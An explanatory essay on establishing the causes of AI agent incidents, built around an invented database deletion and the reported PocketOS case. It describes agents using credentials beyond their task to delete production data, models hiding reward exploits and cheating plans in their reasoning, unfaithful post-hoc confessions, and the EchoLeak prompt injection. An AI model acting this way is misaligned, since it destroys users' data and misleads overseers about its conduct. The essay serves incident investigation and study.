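# Establishing the causes of AI agent incidents from logs, replays and a biased public record

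## Agents, incidents and two questions about causes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It runs commands, reads files, opens web pages or sends requests to other software, and uses the results to choose its next step. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and companies use them to do research, answer customers and place orders. These abilities also let agents do damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and altered the system until the machine became unusable. The people involved in such an incident often disagree about its cause, which matters because they will usually fix whatever they believe the cause to be.

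The scaffold is the software around the model, made up of prompts, tools, permissions, memory and checks. The model can only write the text of a command, such as one that deletes a file. The scaffold passes that text to a tool, which runs it. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of what it saw, wrote, did and got back in one run.

An incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or unauthorized effects. An agent that enters a system without permission has therefore caused an incident even if it leaves everything intact. A near miss is an event that would have been an incident if a check, a person or luck had not stopped it. The OECD, whose definitions many regulators use, has a wider term, "hazard", for any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A password that grants broad access is a hazard as soon as somebody puts it in a file that agents can read.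 A near miss occurs if an agent then tries to delete a database with that password and the database rejects the command.

### An invented example

The case below is invented, and simple enough to take apart.

1. A developer at a small company asks a coding agent to repair the test database, a copy on which programmers try out changes. The database has stopped accepting the agent's login.
2. The agent searches the project's files for another way in and finds a credential (a string of characters that works like a password) in a script unrelated to the task. The hosting company that runs the databases accepts this credential for every database in the account, including the production database, which holds the customers' live data.
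3. The agent writes that the credential presumably reaches only the test system.
4. It asks the hosting company's software for a list of databases, takes the first name on the list for the test database, and sends a command to delete it, intending to build a fresh copy.
5. The hosting company's software carries out the command without asking for confirmation. The production data is gone.

### One incident and many incidents

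"What caused this deletion?" is about one trajectory and its surroundings, while "What usually causes deletions like this?" is about a population of incidents. People easily switch between these questions, but answering one doesn't answer the other.

Even if an investigator with full access proves that a narrower credential would have saved the company's data, we can't infer from one case how often over-broad credentials are involved in such deletions. It might be most of them or one in fifty. The reverse inference fails too. Suppose somebody has counted 100 deletions and found an over-broad credential in 80 of them (these numbers are also invented). The next company to lose a database can't conclude that its own credential was at fault. Its case may be one of the other 20, or its credential may have been broad but played no part because the user had pasted the production password into the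 request.

The count also lacks a comparison with uneventful runs, which a collection of incidents excludes by definition. If 80 out of 100 projects in which nothing went wrong also contain over-broad credentials, then finding them in 80 percent of the deletions is no evidence that they make a deletion more likely.

The two inquiries help each other. Investigators can use a count to decide where to look first in a new case, and the count is built from single-case findings, so it can be no more detailed than they are. Ezell and colleagues take an example from earlier work on classification, in which the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A scheme that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause may classify both the same way.

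### Three kinds of factor

A contributing factor is any condition that made an incident possible or more likely. Ezell and colleagues sort these factors into three kinds. They adapt this idea from "human factors" methods in fields such as aviation, which trace an accident from an organization's practices down to one person's mistake.

System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, human feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did under these conditions. It may overlook an input (an error of observation), misjudge what the input means (understanding), choose a bad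 action (decision-making) or carry out the chosen action wrongly (action execution). These names come from research on people, but Ezell and colleagues use them only to label flaws visible in an agent's output or behavior, without assuming a human-like mind.

Sorted this way, the invented deletion has at least eight contributing factors.

| Condition in the invented example | Kind of factor | Who can change it |
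| --- | --- | --- |
| Training favored finishing a task over stopping to ask (a conjecture) | System: feedback | Model developer |
| The scaffold let a delete command through without a person's approval | System: scaffold | Maker of the coding agent |
| The request said "repair" and set no limits | Contextual: task | User |
| The credential lay in a file that the agent could read | Contextual: information | User |
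| The credential opened every database in the account | Contextual: tools | Hosting company, or the user if narrower credentials were on offer |
| The hosting company's software asked for no confirmation | Contextual: tools | Hosting company |
| The agent inferred without evidence that the credential reached only the test system | Cognitive: understanding | Nobody directly |
| The agent did not ask the user or run a harmless check first | Cognitive: decision-making | Nobody directly |

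The agent made no error of action execution, because the delete command did exactly what the agent wrote it to do. The last two entries in the right-hand column follow from Ezell and colleagues' account, in which cognitive errors come closest to the incident in time but arise from system and contextual factors. People cannot correct the guess itself, so they can only change the training, the scaffold or the surroundings that made it likely or dangerous.

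The conjecture about training has much weaker support than the rest. Anyone with access to the project can confirm that the credential was in the file, but the effect of training on one decision is hard to establish even for the developer. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter its users. OpenAI had complete access to its own training process, yet it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

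Some of the entries could also go in a different category. The missing confirmation is a contextual factor if the hosting company should have supplied it and a system factor if the scaffold should have. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps to find a remedy. That seems right to me as a working rule for investigators, but two careful analysts can then file the same fact under different categories, and anyone who later counts the entries in each category will find a difference that does not exist.

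Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and Copilot would give away confidential data without any action by the user. Using only public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the scaffold's failure to filter it as a system factor, but they could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These errors require different fixes, and investigators would need detailed logs to tell which one occurred.

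### Where the tracing stops

A problem can have several root causes, though most people faced with eight factors want to single out one. *Enhancing insulin administration safety in inpatient care* describes a hospital team that investigated insulin errors. The team counted a factor as a root cause only if the problem would not have occurred without it, the problem could not recur from the same cause once the team had removed it, and no similar situation could arise afterwards. The team found eight such causes and merged them into five.

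This test doesn't give a single answer for the invented example either. The credential's presence in the file, its breadth, the missing confirmation and the guess all meet the first condition, because removing any one of them would have saved the database. This condition is the but-for test, which is harder to apply when the same agent can act differently on each run. Almost nothing meets a strict reading of the third condition, since another agent could later find another credential. So the analyst finds several root causes or none, depending on how strictly she reads the question.

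The chain also has no natural beginning. The credential was in the file because a programmer was in a hurry, and she was in a hurry because the company had promised a customer a new feature. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen (1991) argued that naming causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis, with ethical and legal implications. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), likewise called the choice of a root cause "a purely pragmatic question". Where an analysis stops depends largely on its purpose. An analyst who wants to assign blame tends to stop at the first person or thing that could be held responsible. When Leveson reviewed recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports had stopped at that point, usually with the operators,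 and had never explained why the operators made their errors.

Her best illustration is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. He then typed "R" into the flight computer, where that letter stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes these two events. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, among them:

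- the captain entered the beacon without the usual verification by the other pilot;
- the approach chart and the flight computer used different identifiers for Rozo;
- the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers;
- no worldwide standard governed the makers of navigation databases.

In formal logic, each is enough to explain the sequence. When people choose one as "the cause", we may learn more about them than about the crash.

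Whether the credential opened the production database is a matter of fact, but analysts can differ over which true factor to emphasize as the cause. Leveson also makes a stronger claim, that removing the trigger may achieve little because something else would have set off the same accident. She argues this for the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where years of cost cutting had eroded the safety margin and a similar leak had occurred the year before. The claim would hold for the invented company if its files contained a dozen other broad credentials. If this was the only one, removing it might well have been enough.

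Leveson's systems approach looks for missing control rather than a first event. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a controller, human or automatic, that acts on a model of the system's current state and updates this model from feedback. In the example, the agent was the controller, and its model was wrong about what the credential could reach. The agent's guess therefore explains only part of the incident. The guess also went uncorrected, because the list of databases carried no warning and the delete command required no confirmation. Leveson also distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest level is the events themselves, which are usually unique to one accident. The next is the conditions that produced the events, such as a design flaw or an operator's oversight. The highest is systemic factors, such as production pressure or poor management of change, which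 recur across many accidents. An example at this level would be a company letting agents into its project files without reviewing what those files contained.

An investigator's method also influences which of these levels she examines. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of the accident model behind it. Those causes then typically became the specific problems to fix. The study looked at manuals rather than investigators at work, but its conclusion also applies to the three kinds of factor. The detailed list of factors in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes poisoned training data and vague instructions, but not deadlines, staffing or a company's rules about credentials. Although the paper does not claim that the list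 is complete, an analyst who worked through it line by line could finish the invented case without asking how the company was run.

### Three parties, three causes

Each party that could have prevented the deletion stops looking for causes when it reaches one it can address. An engineer at the user's company stops at the exposed credential, because she can move it out of the file right away. The tool vendor, here the hosting company, has no control over its customers' files but can hold deletions for confirmation, so it stops at the missing confirmation. The model developer controls neither the files nor the database, so it stops at the unsupported guess, which it can try to make rarer through training. Each has found a real contributing factor and a sensible response to it.

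If the parties are looking for someone to blame, each stops tracing causes at someone else's part in the incident instead of its own. The user blames the agent's guess or the vendor's software, the vendor blames a customer who left a powerful credential unsecured, and the developer blames permissions that no agent should have had.

A real case from April 2026 resembled the invented one. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted his production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a credential problem in a test environment and used an access token from an unrelated file. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not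 know it could delete anything. He later confirmed the data had been recovered.

Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards, but Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he called the failures of Railway, his hosting company, "arguably worse" because they were architectural and affected every customer with production data there. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) also notes that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Other people criticized Crane himself. These reports rest largely on his own account, so they are good evidence of where one customer stopped tracing the causes, but weaker evidence of how much each factor contributed to the loss.

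Where analysts stop tracing causes also affects which causes appear most common. Suppose three deletions are identical, but the user writes up one, the hosting company another and the model developer the third. A database that copies the stated causes will then list one exposed credential, one missing confirmation and one model error, and a reader will take them for three different problems. Counts of causes are comparable only if the analysts recorded all the contributing factors they found, or at least stopped by the same rule.

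## Logs, reasoning text and the agent's own explanation as evidence

An analyst can record only the contributing factors that left a trace. For an agent, most of the traces are in the trajectory log. This log may have gaps or errors, and it usually covers only what passed through the scaffold. In the invented deletion example, the log would contain the delete command but not the reason the hosting company's software didn't ask for confirmation.

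### What a full log contains

Different organizations hold different parts of the evidence, and an investigator rarely starts with all of it.

| Item | Question it can answer | Who usually holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt and project rules | What had people told the agent to do or avoid? | Maker of the agent; the user, for project rules |
| User's messages | What was the task, and what limits did it have? | User and maker of the agent |
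| Tool calls, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Maker of the agent; the tool vendor, for requests it received |
| Tool results and other text passed to the model | What information did the model have at each step? | Maker of the agent |
| Reasoning text | What did the model write down before acting? | Model developer; users often see only a summary |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and could somebody run it again in the same way? | Model developer and maker of the agent |
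| Permissions | What could the agent have done? | User and tool vendor |
| State of the outside system, before and after | What did the action change, and can anyone reverse it? | Tool vendor |

In the invented deletion, the agent assumed that the first name on a list was the test database. The delete command looks the same whatever the list showed, so investigators need the tool results to understand the mistake. If the list labeled that database "production", the agent overlooked a plain warning. If the list contained only random strings, nobody could have told the databases apart by reading it, and better labels would be an obvious fix.

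In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an analyst loses without this kind of information. They ran three agent systems on research questions and programming tasks and collected 220 failed runs. In each run, human experts marked the component responsible (such as a planner or a web browsing module) and the step at which failure became inevitable. Language models then tried to find the same component and step from either the full log or one with parts removed.

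| What the analyzing model could read | Right component | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Log without descriptions of the system and task | 57% | 23% |
| Log without each component's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, a 76 percent improvement in finding the right step, is the relative gain from 17 to 30 percent. The analyzing model still picked the wrong step in about 70 percent of runs. The runs were failed tasks rather than harmful incidents, so these percentages may not apply to a human investigating a deleted database.

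Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to missing inputs rather than missing reasoning text. A log of outputs may well include snippets of reasoning, but it doesn't show what input each component received. If a component passes on a wrong date, an analyst who can't see its input can't tell whether it misread a correct source or copied another component's mistake. Chen and colleagues also reviewed an older collection of 184 failures that stored only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of them.

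### What developers should keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers (the organizations that put an agent into use) retain three groups of records and share them with investigators on request:

- **Activity logs.** These are the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the other components, such as filters. Each entry should have a timestamp, anonymized user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component.
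- **System documentation.** This covers the system's architecture and components, its training methods and data, its evaluations and its safety measures. A change log for each new version should list changes to the training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold code.
- **Tool records.** These cover what the agent did or tried to do with each tool, its likely purpose, what the tool returned, and any errors and their causes. They also cover the instructions the agent had for the tool, how it gained access, what information the tool could use for personalization, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction.

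An initial incident report can be much shorter. It would identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools, give settings such as the random seed, and include a redacted log. In severe cases, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have secure access to the scaffold code and the same model version so they can reconstruct the incident.

These records don't last long by default. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A company that discovers damage after five weeks may therefore be too late to get the developer's copy. The paper proposes a default period that developers can extend when an incident needs more investigation, and longer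 storage from the start for some agents, such as those that handle money.

The recommendations are for developers and deployers, who may not be able to see the state of a tool that a vendor runs. When an agent deletes a database at a hosting company, for example, only that company may know what happened to the data afterwards. The vendor's records are also harder for the agent to alter than its own log, which it could change if it had write access. Falsified transcripts appear in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

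### What the agent wrote before, during and after the act

Logs also contain the model's stated reasons for its actions. How far to trust them depends largely on when the model wrote them and for whom.

Reasoning text, also known as a chain of thought, is what the model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It deserves more weight than anything else the agent wrote because it is one of the inputs to the act: a language model produces each new word from the words before it. If a problem is too long for the model to solve in one pass, the model has to work through it in the text. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning text plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite the same work's finding that penalizing a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide the behavior. An investigator should therefore ask the developer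 whether it trained the model against its own reasoning text.

Statements made during the run, such as "I have saved a copy and will now rebuild the table", come next. The agent writes them as it acts, and they influence its later steps. But the model writes them for a reader and can report work it has not done. They are weak evidence of why the agent acted, though an investigator can often check their factual content against the tool calls within minutes.

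Explanations that a user requests from the agent after an incident deserve the least weight. Examples include the Replit agent's statement in 2025 that it had "panicked" and the agent's written confession at PocketOS.

This ranking concerns evidence about the agent's reasons for acting. A late explanation that mentions a file nobody had thought to open can be more useful than pages of vague reasoning text, because investigators can then check the file.

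### How a model explains itself afterwards

When a user asks "Why did you do that?", the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far, ending with that question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model uses the same process to explain its own conduct as it would to explain someone else's.

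A model explaining an earlier action can sometimes draw on the computation that produced it. A language model forms internal numerical states for each token it reads, and it can use the states for earlier tokens when it writes later ones. If the same model reads exactly the same text again, it will form essentially the same states. But scaffolds often drop old reasoning text or replace a long conversation with a summary, and users sometimes switch models partway through, so the original states may not be available. Even when the same model has the full text, it need not base its explanation on those states. Training favors explanations that people find convincing, and raters can seldom check them against the true cause.

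An agent can write a confession with very little access of this kind. If somebody gives the transcript of a deletion to a model that had no part in it, tells the model that it was the agent, and asks why it deleted the data, the model will probably write something just as detailed and remorseful. It can draw on the transcript, the rules that the agent was supposed to follow, and the many human apologies in its training data.

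The way the user asks for an explanation can also affect the answer. "Why did you ignore my rules?" presupposes that the agent ignored them, and models trained on human feedback tend to agree with the user. An angry question is therefore likely to produce an admission, whether or not it is accurate.

### Experiments on reasoning text and self-reports

To test whether reasoning text is faithful, researchers need to know what drove an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward one answer, such as a remark that a professor favored it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

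The team also trained models in settings that contained an exploit, a way to earn reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to use the exploit in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent. So if an agent's reasoning text doesn't mention an influence, an investigator can't conclude that the influence was absent.

Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, since the model can answer these questions without writing much down. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary questions without hints. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two swapped. Some models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer both times, and wrote a plausible argument for each. The rate of these rationalizations was 13 percent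 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The same Claude model looks far less reliable in the hint test, probably because that test catches any influence the model leaves out, whereas the swapped questions catch only rationalizations that end in a contradiction.

Other experiments compare what a model reports about itself with measurements of its internal states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The answer was correct, but the explanation didn't describe what the model had done.

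Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's pattern of internal activity for a concept, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable setting. This is some evidence that models can report on their own states, though they usually failed to.

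Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an incident interview. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The injection changed the model's answer, so that answer drew on something about its earlier states. But the model was also claiming an intention it had never had.

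Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to a 2026 agent. They still show that an investigator needs a better reason to believe a particular self-report than how well it is written.

### The confession at PocketOS

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent deleted the storage volume that held the database's files at the hosting company Railway. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he then asked the agent why it had done this. He printed its reply as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". Futurism noted that his account relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so was not fully reliable.

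The confession mixes several kinds of claim, and different evidence would confirm each of them.

| The agent's claim | What would confirm it | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages | Crane and Railway both agree |
| It did not read Railway's documentation or check the volume's identifier first | The list of tool calls | Only the delete command |
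| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the test copy of the system | Reasoning text from before the command | Nothing |
| It violated every principle it had received | The rules, compared with its actions | The agent's quotations and Crane's statement that they fit his setup |

The claims about what the agent did or failed to do are plausible, and anyone with the full log could check them without asking the agent. Only the guess about staging concerns the agent's reasons. It may be true, but a reader of the transcript would infer the same thing, so the confession adds little evidence for it.

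The claim about violated principles is doubtful even on the evidence in the confession. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a forced push. But deleting a volume through a hosting company's interface isn't a command in git, which is a program that tracks changes to code. To connect the two, the agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than a forced push. That is a fair argument about the rule's purpose, but an engineer who took the confession literally would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, when the prohibition may have been too narrow. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which fits the case better.

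In its confession, the agent listed its failings but didn't mention taking the access token from an unrelated file. Taking the token may be the most important thing the agent did, because the deletion depended on it.

### What only outside records could show

The token's broad access is one of three facts about Railway's system that made the agent's command disastrous. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Railway has an obvious interest in how the incident is explained. He confirms that the token had access to everything in the account, the widest level available. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

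A narrower token might not have saved the data. If the web domains Crane managed with his token belonged to the live service, he would have needed a token for the production environment, and Abdelwahab doesn't list one that can change domains but not delete volumes.

Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, while customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but this was how the API worked. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a post by a customer who deleted the wrong volume with the same API command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The post mentions no agent, so it is useful evidence that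 the missing delay could make a mistaken deletion permanent even without an agent's bad guess. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window.

Third, a February 2026 version of Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane took this to mean that the backups were stored on the volume itself. Abdelwahab describes a "cascading delete", in which deleting one thing also deletes whatever depends on it. That could happen wherever the backups were physically stored. Either way, Crane could no longer see any recent backup.

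The agent could have known these facts only if they had appeared in its context or training data. The API documentation described volume deletion as permanent, so an agent that read it would have had some warning. But no explanation from the agent could establish how Railway's system behaved that day, and Railway based its repairs on its own knowledge of the system.

Even the two companies' accounts don't establish which mistake the agent made. The agent wrote that it had meant to delete a staging volume, while Abdelwahab says it ran the command on a production volume. The agent may have picked the wrong identifier, or staging and production may have shared one volume. Railway's record of which environments used that volume would show which explanation is correct.

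### Whether the data was gone

Early reports described a permanent loss and later ones a full recovery, mostly because they covered different moments. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, but reservations made after that backup were missing, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover them. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Both accounts rely on what Railway and Crane said, but Crane had been in open dispute with Railway days earlier and had little reason to exaggerate its success.

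The backups Crane could see had disappeared, but Railway had other copies. Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. A forum reply to docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery of Crane's data to a snapshot that Railway kept for deletions of whole volumes. Docrocket-mad had lost data through a command inside the database, which left the volume intact, and the reply said Railway could not help.

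"Permanent" was therefore true in the sense that customers could not undo the deletion themselves, but Railway's staff were able to at least once. It is unknown whether they could also have done so for the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, because that thread closed automatically without a recovery.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry dated 27 April, has a summary labeled as AI-generated that records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Anyone counting incidents from such entries would class PocketOS as a permanent loss, although the data was later recovered. It was still an incident, because car rental firms spent a Saturday facing customers whose bookings they could not find. But part of that harm came from the days it took to restore a copy that Railway already had, and neither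 the agent's log nor its confession could have shown that the copy existed.

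## Finding the decisive step by reading the log

Someone has to read the log to find where a run went wrong, even if the log is complete. The reader looks for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. Researchers call this task failure attribution. If several agents worked together, the reader also names the agent that took the step. A log can run to hundreds of steps, so much of the research is about whether a language model can do the reading. A model used this way is called a judge.

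In the invented deletion, the decisive step is taking the credential from the unrelated script, because the data would have survived if the agent had asked the developer for a login instead. An engineer reading the same log might well pick the delete command, because that was the last chance to save the data. That choice is reasonable, but it answers a different question. Judges and the people who grade them also confuse the two questions.

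### How annotators and judges choose a step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task together with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Hand-built systems produced 58 of the runs, and algorithm-generated systems produced the other 126.

The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) followed the same practice. They received the task, the full trajectory and the final outcome, and named the earliest step that directly caused the failure. They had to judge what would have happened if that step had been corrected, but they didn't have to correct it and rerun the agent. Because the runs were long, averaging about 120 steps in one of the two subsets, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested answers first, and the annotators made the final decision. Reading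 those suggestions may have biased the annotators toward them. If one of these models, or a related one, is later tested as a judge against the labels, its score may therefore be inflated.

Labels for the first mistake in a run can differ widely. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares such labels from several sources. For one run on the code of Django, a web framework, the labels included steps 12, 52 and 58, and some sources found no mistake. For a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, most labels fell on step 21 or 23.

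The decisive step is also easy to miss because it often looks harmless. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which an agent clicked the wrong thing at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant web page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong. The problems are easier to see in those later steps, so a reader who scores each step separately will tend to place the failure too late. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination".

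Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and selects a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels decisive. In binary search, it labels one half of the log as containing the error, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

### Accuracy since 2025

Of the three methods, the step-by-step method named the correct step most often, 14.2 percent of the time. That figure is an average over both parts of Who&When, with and without giving the judge the correct answer to the task. The all-at-once method was better at naming the agent, which it got right 53.5 percent of the time. Judges have since improved a great deal, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

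One weakness of Who&When, apart from any problem with the judges, is that its labels are opinions, however careful. For *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) instead took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to some step, injected one error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the injection turned success into failure. This gave them 12,326 failed trajectories on tasks from 26 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and they know where each one went wrong because they put the error there.

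But the wording of a step can reveal that an error was injected there. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only that step's words. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95 percent of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step records that the book isn't there. A person would have to compare the two steps to see the mistake, but the classifier used common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The general-purpose judges GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right on 56 to 59 percent of the same 311 runs.

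A second giveaway in ALFAgent is that its logs contain no reasoning text after the injected error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the ALFAgent labels, and both identified the right step almost every time. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned to find where the reasoning stops, which doesn't help investigate a real incident.

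A third collection, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A word classifier of the same sort found 66 percent of the injected errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the injected errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures. All the coding failures were injected, so part of the difference may come from the kind of task. Even so, an investigator should ask how well a judge did on natural failures, since those are the kind she investigates.

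*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses natural failures from the 126 algorithm-generated runs in Who&When. Eleven judges read each log all at once, with long steps cut to 1,500 characters, and gave one answer per run. GPT-5.5 scored highest, naming the labeled step in 57 runs (45.2 percent), though the data don't show that it is better than the next three judges. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, newer models tested outside the ranking, scored between 45.2 and 50.0 percent over repeated attempts. Some of the misses may be due to wrong labels, since nobody corrected the labeled steps to see whether the runs would then succeed.

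### Scores that require no reading

A score of 45 percent is hard to judge unless we know what someone could score without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three of the five parts of their own collection, always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, and no method they tested on those parts did better.

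Their collection consists of customer service runs in τ-bench, where an agent works for a simulated airline or shop and succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs and checked after each step whether the right state could still be reached. In a batch of 596 failures, only 66 contained a step that made it unreachable. In the others, the agent had typically given up while the task was still possible, for instance by handing the customer over to a human. Since no step in those runs made success impossible, the researchers adopted the convention of labeling the point at which the agent gave up. That point is at or near the end, so the last-step rule scores well mostly because of the convention.

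They then looked only at failures in which replay had confirmed a decisive step. There were 38 of these, and the best positional rule was right in 44.2 percent of them, against 42.5 percent for random guessing. (Guessing does this well because many of the runs are only a few steps long.)

The last-step rule is much weaker on Who&When, where it finds the decisive step in 12 percent of the hand-built runs. But rules that pick other positions do better on the algorithm-generated runs, which changes how the published results look.

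| Method, on the 126 algorithm-generated runs | Right step |
| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 12% |
| Always the first step | 16% |
| Best result published with Who&When in 2025 | 25% |
| Always the second step | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, as Zhao and colleagues tested it | 45% |
| RAFFLES, a system built for failure attribution | 52% |

The rows come from different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Still, the best result of 2025 is no better than always answering "step two". On the hand-built runs it scored 9 percent, below the last-step rule. GPT-5.5 and RAFFLES clearly beat the positional rules, but only about 19 of GPT-5.5's 45 percentage points must come from reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the gain over positional rules instead of the raw accuracy.

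They also found that a judge can score low because it misunderstands which step it is meant to find. Judges in their tests tended to pick an early root cause, while the labels marked the later point of giving up. When the researchers gave one judge, a Mistral model, the labeling convention, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one part of the collection and from 5 to 31 percent on another. The judge had been reading the log for a different purpose, like the engineer who picks the delete command.

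The share of failures that have a step after which success is no longer possible varies widely with the task and the agent. In the same study it was 87 percent for GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks and 8 percent for a coding agent. The step is easier to identify in an irreversible deletion, because the command that destroys the data is a natural point of no return. Other incidents may have no such step, and investigators should be prepared to say so, because a judge that is required to name one will do so even when none exists.

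### Causes and things that accompany failure

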